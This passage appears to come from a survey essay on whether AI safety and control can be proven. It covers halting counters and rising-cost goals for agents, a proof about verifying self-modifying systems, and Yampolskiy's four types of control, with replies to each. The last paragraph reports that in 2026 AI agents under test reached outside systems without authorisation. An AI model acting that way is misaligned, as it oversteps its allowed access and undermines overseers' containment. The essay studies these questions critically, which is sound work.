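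Agents raise another problem. An AI agent runs a model repeatedly, feeding the results of each step into the next, and this loop may never end even though every step does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form

U = R − C(t)

where R is the reward for what it achieves and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter gives a real guarantee if the system can't alter it. The goal is weaker, because it makes the system stop only if the system actually pursues that goal, and whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers specify is the question Melo and colleagues began with.

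Halting doesn't make a system safe, since it could do harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint makes safety possible to check, but not necessarily in a practical amount of time, and that the check may show the system is unsafe.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that proving a system safe today doesn't cover what it becomes after it rewrites its own program. He accepts that a checker could verify one fixed, finite system, though perhaps only with an impossible amount of computation. But he proves that no procedure can decide for every self-modifying system whether the next change will preserve safety. He argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because any system able to check a general AI would be just as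 hard to verify.

This proof has the same limit as the original one, because it concerns all possible changes. A developer could forbid any change that doesn't come with a proof of safety. That would block some harmless improvements, and the system might fall behind a less restricted rival, but each version that ran would have a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita says such methods sacrifice generality, because he defines general AI to include open-ended self-modification. But a system with fixed software could still be better than people at most intellectual work.

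### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method, including giving it good goals. He complains that researchers assume the control problem has a solution, although nobody has proved that it does. According to Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, which announced his 2024 book, he thinks nobody should develop AI without such a proof.

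Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

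He argues that none of these provides both complete control and complete safety. Explicit control fails because of the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge. The other two give up some control for some safety.

The paradox is sound but proves little, because no person can follow that order either, and a machine could report that it makes no sense. The car example also suggests that a compromise can be acceptable, since a passenger whose car stops on the hard shoulder has lost only the ability to stop in a traffic lane. *Is AI alignment impossible*, a forum discussion of his work, argues more generally that AI could still make the future much better than it would otherwise have been, even if the kinds of control he describes are impossible.

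Yampolskiy replies that partial safety isn't enough when a single failure could end humanity. His argument has some force because small yearly risks add up, as they do when many people have access to a very destructive technology. But a risk of 0.01 per cent a year comes to only about 1 per cent over a century, so the size of the yearly risk still matters, and proving that it can't be zero doesn't establish how large it is.

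He also borrows results from other fields, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that the best simple regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Since people can't model a mind far beyond their own, he infers that they can't control it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulation. A cruder limit, such as a locked door, works without a model of whoever is behind it, at least until someone finds a fault in the lock.

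Yampolskiy quotes several opponents fairly. Yudkowsky objects that the claim that safe AI is impossible covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Christiano thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that nobody can solve it. Neither shows that a solution exists, so the general question remains open.

### The practical question

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe. They doubt that people could justifiably have the same practical confidence in superintelligence, and this concern is more serious than the theorem. Pearson (2016), who wrote about an early version of their work, suggested that developers could make an algorithm behave properly from the start. Alfonseca replied that he didn't think it feasible to ensure that a superintelligent system would never cause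 harm. This engineering judgement may be right, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

Good practical reasons support his doubt. A proof of safety needs an exact definition of harm, which nobody has. It also needs an accurate description of the hardware and of how people will respond to what the system tells them. Engineers who verify software usually write it with a proof in mind, whereas the behaviour of today's leading AI models comes from billions of numbers set by training. CSER agrees that AI systems may be hard to predict in practice and considers this a major source of risk.

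In 2026, AI agents under test at more than one company reached outside systems without authorisation. None of these agents was superintelligent, so confinement can fail long before any limit from computability theory matters. Developers paused some work to repair the faults they found, and those repairs would have been impossible if the failures had been mathematically unavoidable. But repairing these faults doesn't prove that no others remain, and a more capable system might find some that its developers missed.
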